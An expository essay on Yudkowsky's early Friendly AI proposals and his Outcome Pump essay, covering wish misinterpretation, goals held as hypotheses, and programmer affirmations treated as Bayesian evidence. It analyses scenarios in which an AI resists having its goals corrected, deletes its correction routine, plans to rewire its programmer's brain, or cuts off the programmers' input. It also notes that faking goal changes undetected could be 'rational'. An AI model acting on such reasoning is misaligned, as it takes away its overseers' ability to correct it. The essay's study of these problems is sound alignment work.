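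A mature AI should be able to see when such a rule no longer makes sense, but a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably malfunctioned. Yudkowsky suggested writing an exception into the rule beforehand, so that the AI could ignore the rule once it had more than human intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was probably safe because an AI would not be tempted to overrate its own intelligence to escape an inconvenient rule, as a person might be, but he had no AI on which to test that claim.

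The other addition is the *wisdom tournament*, in which the AI works out what it would have done had it been slower, more biased or badly misinformed. It then looks for a general rule that would have saved it and that it could plausibly have known at the time. The fourth AI draws on this practice when it recalls having gone over a similar scenario. The harshest tournaments would include false moral teaching and an instinct to kill. Yudkowsky thought running such an altered AI directly seemed "vastly unsafe" because it might escape. His best idea was a "shadowself" whose thoughts the real AI could read, but which could not read the real AI's thoughts. He wasn't sure this solved the problem.

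Yudkowsky wrote both parts in these conversations, so they illustrate the faults better than they support the remedies. The fourth AI also has an easy case, because turning the universe into copies of one man is so drastic that any estimate of the stakes would give it reason to check. A subtler misreading, such as one that leads the AI to flatter the programmer, might never seem important enough to ask about. The programmer also has to explain "love" in words to an AI that has just misunderstood the word, which helps only if the AI gets better at working out what he means.

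### The letter and the spirit of a wish

Yudkowsky pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. A compact group of similar interpretations at the centre satisfies both the letter and the spirit of the wish, and he thought this group arguably defines the spirit. Interpretations that satisfy only the letter are scattered around the edges.

He distinguished two ways to end up at the edge. In a *diabolic* misreading, the wish-granter's own tendencies push it there. A resentful devil or djinn has to obey the words, so it chooses the reading that suits it best. A man who wishes for renewed youth becomes a baby, and one who wishes for a long life becomes a Galápagos tortoise.

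A *golemic* misreading comes from a lack of understanding. In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that comes to life and follows its maker's instructions literally. Yudkowsky borrowed his examples from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, where golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are paper-thin. A golem can't tell which readings its master would find better or worse, so it picks one more or less at random.

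A golem and a devil call for different remedies. More intelligence should help a golem that would do the right thing if it knew what that was, but a devil would use it to find more loopholes. A longer contract might restrain a devil for a while, but it gives a golem more words to misread.

Yudkowsky thought most stories about an AI twisting its orders were diabolic and came from imagining a resentful person inside the machine. He believed that people do bend rules this way, because evolution gave them a bias towards using any escape clause in their own favour. This is partly why they trust a person with absolute principles more than one whose principles have exceptions. He thought an AI would not inherit this bias. He complained that much of the nontechnical debate consisted of "painstakingly phrased wishes with endless special-case subclauses", followed by someone else's suggestion for how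 the AI might misinterpret them. In his glossary, he wrote that people raise the problem "far too often given its relative severity and probability". He also mocked films in which an AI disastrously misinterprets its mission but never needs help with spoken English.

He did allow for better versions of the worry. An AI might obey a wish in spirit and still bring about consequences that nobody foresaw, or it might have an unforeseen tendency that resembles no human motive. The AI in the first dialogue has such a tendency. It starts with something like a golem's mistake, but after the programmer corrects it, it stays on course because of its existing goal, not out of ill will toward him.

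Yudkowsky argued that the problem can be solved because people solve it all the time. Someone who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about paving it over by mistake, spending the rest of their life crossing it, or turning the universe into crossable streets. He concluded that we can trust a mind to interpret wishes it forms itself, as opposed to wishes imposed by somebody else. This shows that at least one kind of mind can avoid such misreadings. But a person crossing the street already has the values and background knowledge that rule out the absurd readings, and the example doesn't show how to put those into a machine.

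Yudkowsky had another answer for people who asked, "But what if the AI interprets [X] to mean [Y]?" He argued that the question makes sense only because everyone listening agrees that Y would be horrible, so they share a standard even if none of them can define it. Hardly anyone confuses a computer mouse with the keyboard beside it, though a clever arguer might prove that a description of the mouse also fits the keyboard. If 95% of the world's people object to an AI wiping out humanity, the programmers have at least one definite target. He conceded that this didn't settle whether they could hit it.

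### Unity of will

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to find whatever in themselves produced a wish and reproduce that in the AI, rather than think of the wish as an order. The AI would then come up with the same wish on its own. He called this agreement *unity of will*.

The idea also applies to safeguards, because an AI that can rewrite itself can remove any safeguard it disagrees with, so the programmers need its consent. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would agree even to limits on its own power if both sides thought about the AI in the third person. People find it hard to think about themselves this way. If John Doe says that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. But two people judging whether a third is trustworthy can reach much the same answer, because neither has a stake in it. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to judge itself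 as it would judge any other new and untested AI, and so to recommend the same safeguards for itself.

For example, the AI could help build a system that records the AI's thoughts in a form people can read and in storage the AI cannot alter. If a later fault made the AI want to hide its thoughts, the record would show that intention before the hiding began. The safeguard would barely hinder an AI that stays Friendly but would greatly hinder one that goes wrong, so it is worth having as long as the AI accepts that it has a significant chance of going wrong.

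Unity of will doesn't require the AI and its programmers to agree about everything. The AI may think the sky is sea-green while the programmers think it is turquoise, but better observations should bring both towards its actual colour, so they can put off the argument. Cooperation is also valuable in itself, and the AI should not break it over a minor difference. This reasoning is convincing for questions of fact but less so for values, because observation can't settle what "love" requires. Yudkowsky needed the rest of his design to make the AI's values converge with those of its programmers.

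This seems circular, because the programmer tries to think like a Friendly AI while the AI studies the programmer to find out what Friendliness is. Yudkowsky answered that both should aim at an idealised, altruistic human being, so neither is simply copying the other. He predicted that the best programmers would at some point seriously try to become Friendly themselves, and admitted that this sounded "a little mystical". His answer describes the attitude programmers should take but includes no procedure for finding the idealised person or for checking whether the AI has found the same one.

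### The Outcome Pump

Six years later, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky made the problem sound much harder. He imagined someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person can't go in, and nobody is near enough to hear a shout, but the person has a device called an Outcome Pump.

The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind, breaks no laws of physics, and works only by changing the odds. If it resets 99% of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The user can also rank outcomes by giving better ones a lower chance of a reset. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the machine breaks down before it happens.

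The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph to identify their mother and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it resets almost every future in which someone presses it. But a burning beam falls and crushes the user before they can reach the button, so the pump doesn't reset.

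This button has the same fault as the patch in the second dialogue. Both rely on the user's reaction to cover everything someone forgot to specify, but the machine can influence that reaction. The AI of 2001 plans to change the programmer's brain so that he will approve, and the pump produces a future in which the user can't object.

Adding conditions doesn't help much. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The Open-Source Wish Project drafted a wish for immortality that specified such details as how fast the wisher's body should heal. Yudkowsky parodied it with a wish for the mother that excludes explosions, crumbling walls, and waiting until the fire is out so that a rescue worker can remove the body. Each exclusion records a judgement that the user would have made on seeing that outcome. People work out such judgements from what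 they value rather than from a list in their heads, and a complete list would have to cover every possible course of events.

The user cares about more than the mother's distance from the fire. They want her alive, healthy and not traumatised. They would prefer to save her without killing the family dog, but would accept the dog's death if necessary. Yudkowsky asked whether they would also accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it matters if the mother has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. Nobody can predict which of these values they will need to judge how the machine gets her out. He concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepted that human morality is finite, in that a message of some fixed length could describe every judgement a person would make, but he thought the message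 would be very long.

He sorted genies into three kinds. Some are too weak or stupid to do much harm. With others, including the pump, no wish is safe. The safe kind shares all the user's standards of judgement, so the user can wish for it to do what they should wish for, and doesn't even need to say so.

The explosion in the story depends on how strongly the user sets the pump to favour distance. Under the pump's rules, the final odds between two outcomes are their ordinary odds multiplied by the ratio of their chances of escaping a reset. Suppose a rescue by firefighters is ordinarily 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws the mother clear. If the user gives the same score to every future in which she is fifty metres away within twenty minutes, the ratio is 1, and the rescue is still 10,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the setting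 favours it by more than 10,000 to 1.

A crude wish might therefore turn out well if the machine pushes gently, but it is no safer than the ordinary course of events. The gentler setting gives the mother the same score alive or dead, so if most people in such fires die before anyone reaches them, the most likely result is that a firefighter carries out her body. A powerful machine that looks for the highest possible score would depart from the ordinary course of events. Yudkowsky pointed out that a nuclear weapon would move the mother further than a gas explosion, and that a still more powerful genie could fling her out of the solar system.

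### What changed between 2001 and 2007

Yudkowsky's recommendations stayed almost the same. In both works he thought that writing longer and more careful orders was futile, and that a machine would be safe only if it shared the values behind the order. The safe genie he described in 2007 is very close to his earlier idea of "unity of will."

The distinction between diabolic and golemic misreadings disappeared, since the pump has no mind and so can't resent or misunderstand its user. It also fails differently from the golem of 2001, which picks a random reading because it can't tell good ones from bad, a fault that more intelligence might fix. The pump selects whatever outcome scores highest, so more power takes it further from what the user wanted.

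In 2001 Yudkowsky took the ease with which people avoid absurd readings as proof that a mind could do it, but in 2007 he gave the same ease as the reason people underestimate the difficulty. It would never occur to a human rescuer to blow up the building, so "get my mother out" sounds like a much safer wish than it is. He compared this with biologists who had expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism. The biologists had not considered this because they thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. The two lessons are compatible, because people may share values quite reliably while having little idea how many they share.

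Most importantly, the later essay leaves out conversation. The fourth AI of 2001 suspects that it is wrong, asks, and learns from the answer. The pump can do none of this, and it prevents its user from pressing the only button that could correct it. The essay's argument is therefore strongest against a machine that receives a goal once and then pursues it as hard as it can, and weaker against one that keeps trying to find out what people want, which is what most of CFAI was about. The essay does not propose how to build the safe kind of genie.

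Some readers thought the essay claimed that a superintelligence could not understand human values. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note calling this a misrepresentation. He wrote that the essay is about the complexity of what people would need to get an AI to *want*, and that he would have used an AI as the central example if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. His account fits the essay, which makes no claim about what an AI could learn or predict.

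But *value is complex and fragile*, a retelling from 2012, gives some support to the other reading. It compares an advanced AI directly to an Outcome Pump and argues that a mind that didn't evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do". Its example is a cake recipe, which never tells the cook to leave out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. Taken literally, this is a claim about knowledge, and an AI that lacked only knowledge could get it by studying people or asking them. The AI in the first dialogue, by contrast, went ahead after the programmer had told it that it was wrong.

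## Goals held as hypotheses, or external reference semantics

Yudkowsky's *external reference semantics*, the design behind the fourth dialogue, has the AI treat its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which it calls Friendliness, and collect evidence for and against them. Such an AI has no fixed supergoal content, only a label for that outside thing and a set of beliefs about it that vary in probability.

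### Why an AI that is certain of its goals resists correction

Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI judges the deletion by the goals it has now. If it stops the programmers, its later self will work towards all three of those goals. If it lets them go ahead, its later self will work only towards G1 and G2. The AI therefore blocks the deletion.

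The AI can reach this conclusion just by judging each future by its present goals, without any wish to survive or dislike of its programmers. Yudkowsky relied on the same habit to prevent wireheading, but it protects bad goals as well as good ones. He mentioned one exception in a footnote. If somebody threatens to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals, changing them may be rational, though pretending to change them would be better still if the AI could do so without being caught.

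*Re: FAI and SSSM*, a December 2002 message to the SL4 list, argues that an AI of this kind will also remove any part of itself whose effect is to change its top-level goals. If the programmers had installed a routine for receiving corrections, the AI would have a reason to delete the routine before anyone used it. The message adds that this feels wrong to people because they treat moral arguments as uncertain statements about something outside themselves. A man who hears a case against eating meat may decide that the case is bad, but he doesn't reject it on the grounds that believing it would lead him to eat less meat.

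Subgoals don't cause this trouble, because they are only predictions. If the AI pursues S1 only because it expects S1 to lead to G1, and then learns that S1 doesn't, it loses nothing by dropping S1.

The AI can also see this in advance. Abandoning S1 today for no reason would be a mistake, but it makes sense to have a rule of abandoning S1 *if evidence turns up against it*, because the AI expects such evidence mainly in cases where S1 really is useless. Similarly, a commuter who plans to drive over a bridge doesn't want to give up her route, but she still wants to hear on the radio if the bridge is closed.

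Yudkowsky wanted the AI to take this attitude to its supergoals. If G3 is a guess about what Friendliness includes, protecting it against all evidence could defeat the purpose of having it, just as the commuter would defeat her own purpose by switching off the radio.

### Three ways to represent one goal

An AI that can think about its own goals needs a way to describe them to itself. Yudkowsky compared three descriptions that sound almost the same but lead to very different behaviour.

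Suppose an AI's goal is to achieve whatever its concept number G0025 contains, and that concept happens to be named "Friendliness". The AI considers replacing the contents of G0025 with something easy, such as keeping a disk drive spinning. It imagines the resulting future and concludes that this future achieves whatever G0025 contains, since by then G0025 contains only the spinning disk. This AI would let the programmers correct its goals, but it has just as good a reason to accept any other change. Yudkowsky classed this failure as a wireheading error.

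Another AI aims directly at what a list describes, such as fulfilling people's requests and not doing to them what they do not want. It would not replace the list with a spinning disk, because then nobody's requests would be fulfilled. But it would resist an improved list for the same reason. Yudkowsky called this AI, the one that blocks the deletion of G3, "too stable".

Yudkowsky recommended a design in which the AI aims at something external that the list only approximates. The AI then distinguishes Friendliness itself, the evidence about Friendliness, and the current best description of it, which has a probability of 92% in his example. A spinning disk is still unattractive to the AI, because rewriting a description doesn't change what it describes. A correction from the programmers is welcome because it is evidence that the description was inaccurate.

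For most purposes the AI can treat its description of Friendliness as Friendliness itself. It has no other knowledge of Friendliness, so it checks plans against the description. The distinction matters only when something might change the description, because it then determines whether the AI fights its programmers.

### Why the AI can't look up the real thing

An obvious objection is that everything an AI thinks is inside the AI, so it can never aim at anything outside. Yudkowsky put this in programmers' terms. A pointer is a stored address, and to *dereference* it is to fetch whatever is at that address. If the AI dereferences its concept of Friendliness, it gets another piece of its own memory, and if it dereferences that, it gets another, without ever reaching Friendliness.

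He thought this picture of how thoughts refer to things was wrong. When someone thinks that the sky is blue, the thought is already about the sky. A thinker needs an extra step only to think about the *concept* of the sky, for example to notice that a child's idea of the sky differs from an astronomer's. Thinking about that thought takes another step, and so on. People can manage perhaps four or five such levels before they lose track, so the series is finite in practice. If the extra step were needed to reach the outside world instead, the series would never end.

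The AI therefore needs only to keep the two kinds of thought apart and apply different rules to them. A seed AI can easily change the colour in its concept of the sky to green, but it has to understand that this doesn't change the sky itself. Yudkowsky allowed that this understanding could be an explicit belief or just a pattern in the AI's behaviour, and he wanted it to cover all of the AI's ideas about external things, including its goals.

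He also explained how an AI that confused the two could discover its mistake. Suppose it decides that a hot stove is cool, edits its concept of the stove to match, and rests a robot hand on it. It expects its sensors to report a cool stove, but they report a hot one, and the failed prediction shows the AI that editing its ideas doesn't change the world. An AI determined to deceive itself could alter the sensor reports too, but a merely confused one would see no need to, since it would expect them to show a cool stove anyway.

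This answers the objection that reference to outside things is impossible, but it helps less with Friendliness in particular. Observing a stove can correct a wrong idea about it, but no sensor detects that an action was unFriendly. In the simplest version of the design, the AI's only evidence about Friendliness is what people tell it.

### A programmer's word as evidence

Yudkowsky listed "Bayesian programmer-affirmed supergoals" first among the topics he named when he announced the first draft. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A *programmer affirmation* is a programmer's statement that the AI treats as evidence under this rule.

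In the full document, Yudkowsky described a simple AI that a company might sell for searching through data. It values efficiency because that helps it fulfil users' requests, and it fulfils users' requests because it is 98% confident that doing so leads to Friendliness. Users can press a button when they are happy with a result, and the programmers can type "You have been Friendly" or "You have been unFriendly". Eventually, the AI fulfils a request, the user presses the button, and the programmers type that it has been unFriendly. From several such cases, the AI may work out a rule about which requests to refuse, such as Yudkowsky's example that fulfilling a request from Saddam Hussein leads to unFriendliness.

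The AI listens to the programmers because it believes that they know about Friendliness and that their knowledge causes what they type. To show how much one sentence should move such an AI, Yudkowsky took some action X that the AI is 90% sure is Friendly. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds, divided according to whether X is Friendly and what the programmer says about it:

| | Says "Friendly" | Says "unFriendly" | Says nothing | All worlds |
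|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 72,100 | 9,009 | 18,891 | 100,000 |
| Chance that X is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% | 90% |

When the AI hears the programmer's sentence, it can rule out every world in which the programmer says something else. If the programmer says that X is Friendly, the AI must be in one of the 72,100 worlds in the first column. X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises from 90% to 99.86%. If the programmer says that X is unFriendly, only 9,009 worlds remain. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of those, so the AI's confidence that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%.

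The sentence is such strong evidence because the AI would almost never hear it if it were false. In these figures, the programmer wrongly condemns a Friendly action once in 10,000 times. If that happened once in 100 times, there would be 900 false alarms instead of 9, and the sentence would make the AI only 91% sure that X was unFriendly. It matters far less how often the programmer speaks up about actions that really are unFriendly. If the programmer did so half as often, the AI would still be 99.80% sure.

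Yudkowsky introduced Bayes' theorem with an unreliable medical test. In his example, 1% of people have cancer, and the test misses 2% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 98 with cancer and 990 without it test positive. A positive result therefore means only a 9% chance of cancer, although most people guess 90%. An AI that expected its programmers to be as unreliable as this test would learn rather little from them.

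He used the same numbers, reversed, for a question of fact. An AI that thinks there is only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries will be 99.90% sure of it after the programmers say so. In this design, the AI learns what is Friendly in the same way it learns what is true, and it has no more reason to resist being told about Friendliness than about facts.

The figure for silence is somewhat suspect. Yudkowsky called it an unintended consequence of assuming that programmers are more likely to comment on unFriendly actions than on Friendly ones. Under that assumption, silence is a slight sign of consent and raises the AI's confidence that X is Friendly from 90% to 95.24%. That is reasonable if the programmer has looked at X and could have objected. If the programmer has gone home, silence is just as likely whether X is Friendly or not, and the AI should stay at 90%. An AI that mistakenly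 counted each quiet day as new evidence would be 99% sure after three days in which nobody had looked at X.

All the figures are illustrative. Yudkowsky said he had chosen the proportions with care, but he wasn't certain that an AI should use numerical probabilities at all. The programmers also supply the AI's belief that programmers are reliable, so the calculation is only as reliable as their honesty and judgement.

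### Acting on a description that may be wrong

An uncertain AI still has to choose what to do. Yudkowsky gave the example of a plan that has a 90% chance of meeting the current description of Friendliness, where the description itself has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that the plan is Friendly is then

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

or 81%.

This assumes that the two chances are independent, and even then 81% is a lower bound. The plan might turn out to be Friendly although the description was wrong, in the way that someone with a bad map can still reach the right town. If q is the chance of that happening when the description is wrong, the full figure is

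0.81 + 0.10 × q

which lies somewhere between 81% and 91%. With q at one half, it is 86%. The correction is small here, but it would matter a great deal to an AI with a poor description. If the AI were only 20% sure of its description, multiplying would give the plan an 18% chance of being Friendly, while most ordinary harmless actions would in fact be fine.

Yudkowsky thought a single percentage for a whole description was too crude. He expected a reasonably mature AI to hold many separate conclusions about Friendliness with different degrees of confidence, and to recognize large areas where it didn't know the answer. It might be almost certain that Friendliness rules out killing people but have little idea what Friendliness requires when two people make conflicting requests.

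Doubt about the description makes little difference to everyday choices. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of meeting the description and another has an 80% chance. Multiplying both by 0.90 to account for the doubt gives 81% and 72%, so the first plan is still better. The AI can therefore act without reconsidering what Friendliness is at every step.

The doubt stops cancelling out when a plan would affect what the AI can learn later. Cutting the cable to the programmers' keyboard might save the AI some interruptions without changing how well its next few actions fit the description, but it would also leave the AI stuck with the 10% chance that the description is wrong. The AI can recognize this as a bad plan without knowing what the error might be, because it knows that it is more likely to discover the error if it keeps receiving evidence, and more likely to achieve Friendliness if it knows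 what Friendliness is.

In the table of possible worlds, if the AI cuts the cable and always treats X as Friendly, it is right in 90,000 worlds out of 100,000. If it leaves the cable alone and treats X as Friendly unless the programmer objects, it is right in 98,991. Listening to the programmer removes about nine-tenths of its errors. Nearly all the remaining errors are cases where X was unFriendly and the programmer said nothing.

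The same calculation changes how the AI responds when the programmers try to delete G3. The AI starts out 90% confident that G3 belongs to Friendliness. The programmers' attempt amounts to typing that this is false, and the AI's confidence drops to 0.10%. The AI now judges a future without G3 to be better, by the standard of Friendliness, than a future with it. The AI that was certain of G3 judged both futures by a list of goals that included G3, so it always preferred the future with G3.

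### Why the AI would want to ask

The higher goal in the second dialogue had led the AI to plan brain surgery on its programmer, so Yudkowsky said that letting the programmers make changes must not be a goal placed above Friendliness. He wanted the AI to value correction purely as a means. Since the current description of Friendliness doesn't mention correction, he treated it as a means to the part of Friendliness that the AI doesn't know yet. He described questions and corrections, metaphorically, as child goals of this unknown content.

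An AI could reason its way to this in two ways. A fairly simple AI could go through the possibilities one at a time. Suppose that Friendliness is either X or Y:

- If it is X and the AI asks the programmers, they will probably say X, and the AI has a 90% chance of choosing X. If it doesn't ask, it has a 50% chance.
- If it is Y and the AI asks, they will probably say Y, and the AI has a 90% chance of choosing Y. If it doesn't ask, it again has a 50% chance.

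Asking is better in both cases, so the AI should ask even though it does not know which case it is in. A more capable AI could skip the list and reason more generally that, whatever Friendliness turns out to be, asking the programmers is a good way to find out. Yudkowsky noted that this takes less work but requires the AI to think about abstract properties and to generalise from experience.

If V is how much better the right choice is than the wrong one, and c is the cost of asking, the AI should ask whenever

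(0.90 − 0.50) × V > c

This is the earlier comparison between a ten-second delay and the loss of the Midwest, now allowing for the possibility that the answer might be wrong. The bracket shows how much asking improves the AI's chance of choosing correctly, and the AI's own doubt affects only the second number in it. An AI that is 90% likely to choose correctly without help gains nothing by asking someone whose answer would also leave it at 90%, however unsure it remains. Under this design, an AI therefore defers to its programmers only to the extent that it thinks they know something it doesn't.

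This kind of deference also has a drawback, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in his advice to companies. A business might not want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive that layoffs should be avoided just in case they are unFriendly. In a product that handles thousands of routine requests, c is significant and V is usually small. An AI that estimates the stakes about right will seldom ask, but one that overestimates them will ask often enough to be a nuisance, and its owners will be tempted to turn the feature off.

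### Weights that are only called probabilities

A programmer could imitate goals held as hypotheses with little effort. Yudkowsky listed what a system would need to have "probabilistic supergoals" and nothing else. It would attach a number to each supergoal, pass those numbers on to the subgoals, adjust them from time to time, and be able to imagine futures in which they had changed. He then warned that such a system would probably fail. It is mathematically the same as a system with several supergoals of different strengths that rise or fall after certain events, and he wrote that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one."

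Suppose the number attached to X rises whenever the words "X is Friendly" arrive from the keyboard. If the AI judges a future by the numbers it will have then, it can score well by sending itself whatever words put all the weight on the easiest goal. If it judges by the numbers it has now, it will try to stop the words from arriving, because any adjustment would make its later self pursue something else. The AI that served concept G0025 and the AI that served a fixed list had these same faults. Yudkowsky predicted that the supposed goals would become stand-ins for the signals that adjust them. The signals would then be correct by definition, and the programmers would have only "the temporary illusion of flexibility".

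A real probability behaves differently when the AI interferes with the signal. In the table, the words "X is Friendly" count as evidence because they are 80 times as likely when X is Friendly as when it isn't. If the AI types the words itself, they appear whether or not X is Friendly. The ratio falls to 1, so the AI's confidence stays at 90%, where it started. Threatening the programmer until he types them has the same result. The AI has no reason to do either, as long as it understands where the words came from and why that matters.

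The protection therefore depends on what the AI believes causes the programmers' messages. As long as the programmers type honestly and accurately, an AI that cares about Friendliness and an AI that cares about keystrokes will behave alike, and the programmers may not be able to tell which one they have. Yudkowsky proposed teaching the difference with cases in which the keystrokes don't match what the programmer meant. For example, the programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects the typo, and explains that it came from a mistaken keystroke. An AI with enough general intelligence to follow the explanation can then form the idea that the programmer has an intention, which the keystrokes sometimes fail to convey.

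This is a sensible way to teach, and it directs the AI's attention from what the programmer typed to what the programmer meant. But a programmer who meant to type "Friendly" might have been wrong about whether the AI had been Friendly, and correcting the typing error doesn't reveal that.

Yudkowsky thought that external reference semantics was "relatively simple and unambiguous" and that programmers could add it to any existing AI that stored its goals as data it could reason about. He didn't describe anyone doing so. His warning suggests that it would be easy to build a system that fit the description only superficially, and he gave no test for distinguishing such a system from a real implementation from the outside.

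### When the programmers have nothing left to tell the AI

Yudkowsky wrote that an AI needs this design once it can resist changes to its supergoals, or can form the idea that protecting them from all change would be the best way to fulfil them. Until then, the programmers can edit a bad goal, but afterwards they may not be able to. He advised any company that seriously expected its AI to surpass humans to install each such feature one stage before the AI would need it.

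He also identified a point, which he called the *Bayesian Boundary*, at which the design stops working as intended. A message is evidence only if the AI couldn't predict it. A superintelligence might understand its programmers so well that it knew in advance what they would say on any subject, so hearing it would add next to nothing. In the formula for asking, the AI's chance of choosing correctly would be the same with or without the question, and V would no longer matter, however large it was.

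Beyond the boundary, he wanted the AI to act on what the programmers *would have* said, provided they would have said it for valid reasons. He admitted that this would be annoying in a person, since no human can predict another well enough for the prediction to replace the real answer. He thought a superintelligence could, but he recommended a rule that the AI wait until it was sure, in case it overestimated itself.

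But external reference semantics doesn't specify what counts as a valid reason. The AI can doubt its description of Friendliness and has a source of better descriptions, but it can't doubt the arrangement itself, including the assumption that Friendliness is something its programmers know about. If the arrangement is flawed, even perfect knowledge of everything the programmers might say won't repair it. Yudkowsky concluded that the design was a necessary foundation but would not survive a hard takeoff "except by accident". He wanted programmers to add the missing parts, which would let the AI question its whole goal system, while they could still change the AI from outside.

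## What happens when the programmers themselves are wrong

An AI built on external reference semantics learns from its programmers both what Friendliness is and how far to believe what they say. To a young AI, "programmers are reliable" is itself a statement typed by a programmer. Yudkowsky thought an AI could accept this circular claim as long as it was true, although people distrust a speaker who vouches for himself. If the programmers attach 95% confidence to each of 100 statements, and 95 are correct, the AI was right to believe them.

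### A ceiling on trust

The circularity still limits how far the AI can trust its programmers. Suppose a mature AI reads the Internet, learns something about human nature, and decides that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are badly deluded and have overstated their confidence in everything they told it. They can't talk this figure down. Deluded programmers would insist on their own reliability as firmly as sound ones, so by Bayes' theorem their insistence is no evidence either way. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI's confidence in anything they affirm would never exceed 99.8%, unless it found some other reason to trust them. (The exact ceiling is slightly higher, because deluded people are sometimes right by luck.)

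Writing beliefs directly into the source code doesn't help, because a seed AI reads its source code and eventually realises who wrote it. Yudkowsky used this argument against designs that relied on "unbreakable" prohibitions. But he didn't expect a doubt of 0.2% to end the AI's cooperation. He hoped the AI would estimate its own chance of falling into a delusion at more than 2%, which would still give it good reason to keep its safeguards.

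Programmers who exaggerate their confidence make matters worse. If a programmer claims 99% confidence in each of 100 statements, and the AI tests them and finds only 95 true, it will probably take "99%" from her to mean 95% in future. It would then give her claims odds of 19 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, even when she has good grounds for 99%.

A deliberate lie does more damage than an honest mistake because it gives the AI reason to expect other lies. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the programmers are wrong about some question and, independently, a 5% chance that they taught the AI a faulty method for catching such errors. Both failures will occur in only 1 case in 400, so the AI can use the method to check the claim. But if there is a 5% chance that the programmers are lying, and liars would also have tampered with the method, the AI learns nothing from a reassuring result.

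A slight suspicion of this kind needn't do much harm. The problem is serious when an AI catches its programmers lying about something basic to its goals, and then catches them telling more lies to protect the first. It then has reason to doubt nearly everything they gave it, including its code. Yudkowsky called this a *philosophical crisis*, meaning a discovery that leads an AI to abandon its core beliefs through sound reasoning. What the AI does next depends on whether it knows anything about Friendliness that doesn't rest on the programmers' word. Yudkowsky added two layers to the design to deal with such cases.

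### Shapers and anchors

The layer called *shaper/anchor semantics* addresses how the programmers know what is Friendly. Yudkowsky approached this with the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic. Its programmers tell it that vehicle 4,383 should travel at 40 miles per hour, then say the same of vehicle 4,384, and so on through thousands of vehicles. A falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they reach vehicle 4,145.

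An AI will guess 40 if it suspects a common reason behind its orders, but it has no basis for a guess if it expects no pattern in them. Even a very weak guess is enough for the AI to act on when it has no reason not to. If it sees a 10% chance that its goal stays the same over time, and a 10% chance that the programmers would have said 40, then there is a 1% chance that moving the vehicle serves its goal, and it will move the vehicle.

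A *shaper* is anything that produces or modifies a person's moral judgements. Some shapers are principles, such as the moral equality of all people, and others are habits of thought, such as expecting every exception to have a cause. Yudkowsky imagined somebody proposing that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much. Most people would reject this because they see no reason for it. The proposer might then claim that these people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get. The argument is bad, but by making it the proposer concedes that unequal treatment needs a reason, and anyone can check whether the claim about mimes is true.

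If a programmer gave this order, an AI that knew only the programmers' conclusions could do little but obey or refuse. An AI that understood the shapers could still require a reason for the order, find that the claim about mimes was false, and work out what the programmer would have concluded without the error. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to correct the people who taught it its goals in this way.

People often can't give all their reasons. An *anchor* marks a judgement whose causes the AI doesn't fully know, as when a programmer says that an action seems wrong but she isn't sure why. If the argument she offers later turns out to be wrong, the AI looks for a possible better reason, perhaps by questioning her, instead of simply dropping the judgement. Programmers can't use anchors to make a prohibition permanent. If they attach anchors to everything because they are nervous, the AI will trace all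 the anchors to that nervousness, and will discard them together if it has independent grounds for thinking the nervousness unjustified.

Shapers explain where the AI's goals came from but aren't goals themselves, so the AI has no reason to satisfy them by rewiring people's brains, as the AI in the second dialogue wanted to do. Yudkowsky admitted that a badly built AI might still go wrong this way. He also expected a young AI to be poor at moral philosophy, and admitted that its understanding of shapers might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible.

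### Repairing a goal system from its history

*Causal validity semantics*, the design behind the third dialogue, has the AI see itself as the result of what its programmers were trying to do, and look for causes that interfered. These include bugs, typing errors, radiation that flips a bit of memory, and the programmers' own mistakes about how to design a goal system. The AI then rewrites itself as they should have written it, much as it would correct a typo. If it means to type "friendly" and an unplanned "q" appears after "fr", it deletes the "q" and carries on with "i", unless it has some reason to think that "frqendly" is better.

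This applies even to causal validity semantics. If the programmers get a "horrible sinking sensation" and decide they should never have built the AI this way, it should be able to agree and change.

The AI may also suspect that its programmers are so wrong about its purpose that it would do better to look for one alone. Reassurance can't remove this suspicion, for the same reason that it can't remove the 0.2% doubt, so the design relies on what Yudkowsky called the *rule of derivative validity*, the principle that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. The AI got both its goals and its standards for judging goals from people. If human moral thinking is worthless, so are those standards, and the AI has no basis for choosing a different purpose unless it can explain where that purpose would come from.

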